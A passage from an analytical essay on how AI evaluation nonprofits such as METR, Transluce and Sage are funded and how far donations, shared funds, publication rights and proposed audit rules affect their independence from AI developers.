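Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, may accept money from developers and their employees, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from each group. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6 percent, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce also reports whether it has funding from competitors of a company it evaluates. This matters because a gift from Anthropic's staff could bias a test of GPT as easily as a test of Claude.

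| Source of support | METR | Transluce | Sage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Refuses it | Allows it, with disclosure; received none in 2025 | None known |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them | Allows them, with disclosure; 38% of 2025 revenue | $5,000 that Neel Nanda directed while at Google DeepMind |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Allows it, with disclosure | Sought it in 2025; none known |

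Sage doesn't appear to have published a rule on any of the three. It may still be less tied to developers than METR is, because it seems to pay for its models. But Sage asked for help getting free credits, so this independence appears to come more from circumstance than principle.

METR could pay for its use of public models, as Sage does. That would end one favor that developers do for it, though money wouldn't buy the hidden reasoning they also give it. The $600,000 worth of free credits that thieves used is less than 1 percent of the $71 million METR raised, but METR's own use may cost much more.

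Both nonprofits' rules on employees have gaps. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so an engineer could resign, keep the shares and donate the next day without appearing in the figure. METR's ban stops a junior Anthropic engineer from giving even $100 but doesn't cover investors, so Tallinn, one of the company's first backers, can give METR hundreds of thousands of dollars through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

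In another way, METR's rule is broader than it looks. It would apparently have barred METR from accepting a grant like Nanda's because a Google DeepMind employee directed it, even though the money came from his Manifund budget.

### When refusing money increases dependence

A group that turns down one kind of donor relies more on those that remain. Suppose a group gets a share s of its income from its largest foundation and a share e from developers' employees. If it refuses the employees' money and can't replace it, the foundation's share becomes:

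s / (1 − e)

If a group gets 38 percent of its funding from employees, as Transluce did, and 40 percent from one foundation, refusing the employees' money raises the foundation's share to 0.40 / 0.62, or about 65 percent. The group would no longer rely on people who own shares in the companies it tests, but the foundation could close it by withdrawing its support.

Following METR's rule would have cost Sage only about 1 percent of AI Digest's listed 2025 funding. The cost could be much higher in future, since Anthropic's staff are likely to become a large source of donations for AI safety. If Sage refused all of those donations, it would lose one of its best chances to rely less on Coefficient Giving.

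METR's ban doesn't clearly cover pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose grants it accepts. An Anthropic employee who gives to such a fund without naming METR hasn't clearly directed a donation to METR. Pooling makes it harder for the employee to reward or punish METR, but also harder for readers to see where the money came from.

### What other kinds of money would change

More donors would protect Sage against influence because no single donor could threaten its survival. METR's listed donors, for example, range from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street to the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. But a wider range would do little about selection if every new donor liked Sage for the same reason. More donors would also take up staff time. If each of ten donors required two weeks of applications and reports a year, the work would take 20 weeks, or 14 percent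 of the time of the 2.75 staff in Sage's Continuation budget.

Matching pledges such as Tallinn's push a group to find other donors, since he can supply at most half of the matched money. But they also give those donors more power over the group. If a foundation withdraws a $100,000 gift and no one replaces it before the deadline, the group loses $200,000. The other donors may also share Tallinn's views, in which case matching doesn't address selection.

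Some proposals would take money from the developers but stop them from choosing who gets it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and regularly rotate them among the companies. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from it in consulting fees.

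A smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, already exists. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, including Tallinn. Its second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, and two of those projects involved groups of interacting agents. A grant of the average size, about $455,000, would make a real difference to Sage.

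With pooling, Anthropic can't cut off an evaluator on its own, but the companies still share an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The pool also needs someone independent to run it. The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund at first but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Management then passed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects, which is almost the opposite of what the Village does.

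Government funding would make experimenters less dependent on donors who fear AI or own shares in AI companies. METR receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. However, governments have interests of their own, such as attracting investment from AI companies, and an election can end a program. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have criticized work on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, so a grant from the institute might come with pressure to run more controlled tests. Such tests would probably improve the Village's science, but the funder would still be influencing how it works.

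### Publication rights

A right to publish, written into the contract before anyone sees the results, protects findings in a way that varying the mix of donors cannot. METR's 2026 risk assessment shows that developers will sometimes agree to this. METR sent the four companies a draft about a week before publication as a notice, without asking for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

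The right covered only that report. Although OpenAI took part in the assessment, which began in February, METR still needed its approval in June for a report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also still had reason to consider the companies' feelings as it wrote, because they could decline to take part next time. To remove that pressure, a contract would also have to guarantee later access, and a developer would have little reason to sign such a contract.

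As an ordinary customer, Sage doesn't need anyone's approval to publish its posts. It would need to negotiate publication rights only if it accepted early or deeper access, and it might then be worse off.

### Rules for auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system like the one that checks companies' accounts. An auditor would use nonpublic information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would look at the whole company instead of one model at a time. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

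- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more nonpublic information and relies less on the company's statements. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper's safeguards for independence include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Waiting periods would make hiring harder at a time when METR can't fill its jobs, since many people with the right skills work at the developers. The paper's contributors include staff of METR,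 Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch, some of whom might work under these rules.

The Village falls outside this scheme because Sage has no known access to nonpublic information and doesn't verify developers' claims. Sage might benefit from one recommendation, a safe harbor for good-faith safety research, but Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established best practices. No such practices exist yet for running 27 agents on the internet for months.

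Embedded evaluators are even further from Sage's work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He named METR as a possible evaluator. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, and later that month six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

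CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that, despite the pledges, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between the evaluators and the companies, with no uniform rules. Evaluators inside a company are also of limited use if the staff are afraid to talk, and OpenAI had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

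Gyges's main objection to Amodei's plan is that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. This objection supports an audit law such as Illinois's, which can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Even under such a law, an auditor can still depend on the company if the company chooses and pays it. The law would also do little for a charity whose agents sell stickers and organize parties, because such a project isn't an audit.

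These plans could still affect the Village indirectly. If every large developer needs evaluators, engineers who can build and monitor agents will cost more to hire, and donors may come to take formal audits more seriously than work like the Village's. Sage could then lose staff and money to groups that depend more on developers than it does.

Sage could adopt some of the auditors' rules without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and Sage could write one that covers donors who also act as advisers. It could also list its funders and how much they gave, as Epoch does, and report each year what share of its income comes from people at AI companies. These steps would take a few days of work, and Sage wouldn't have to turn down any money.
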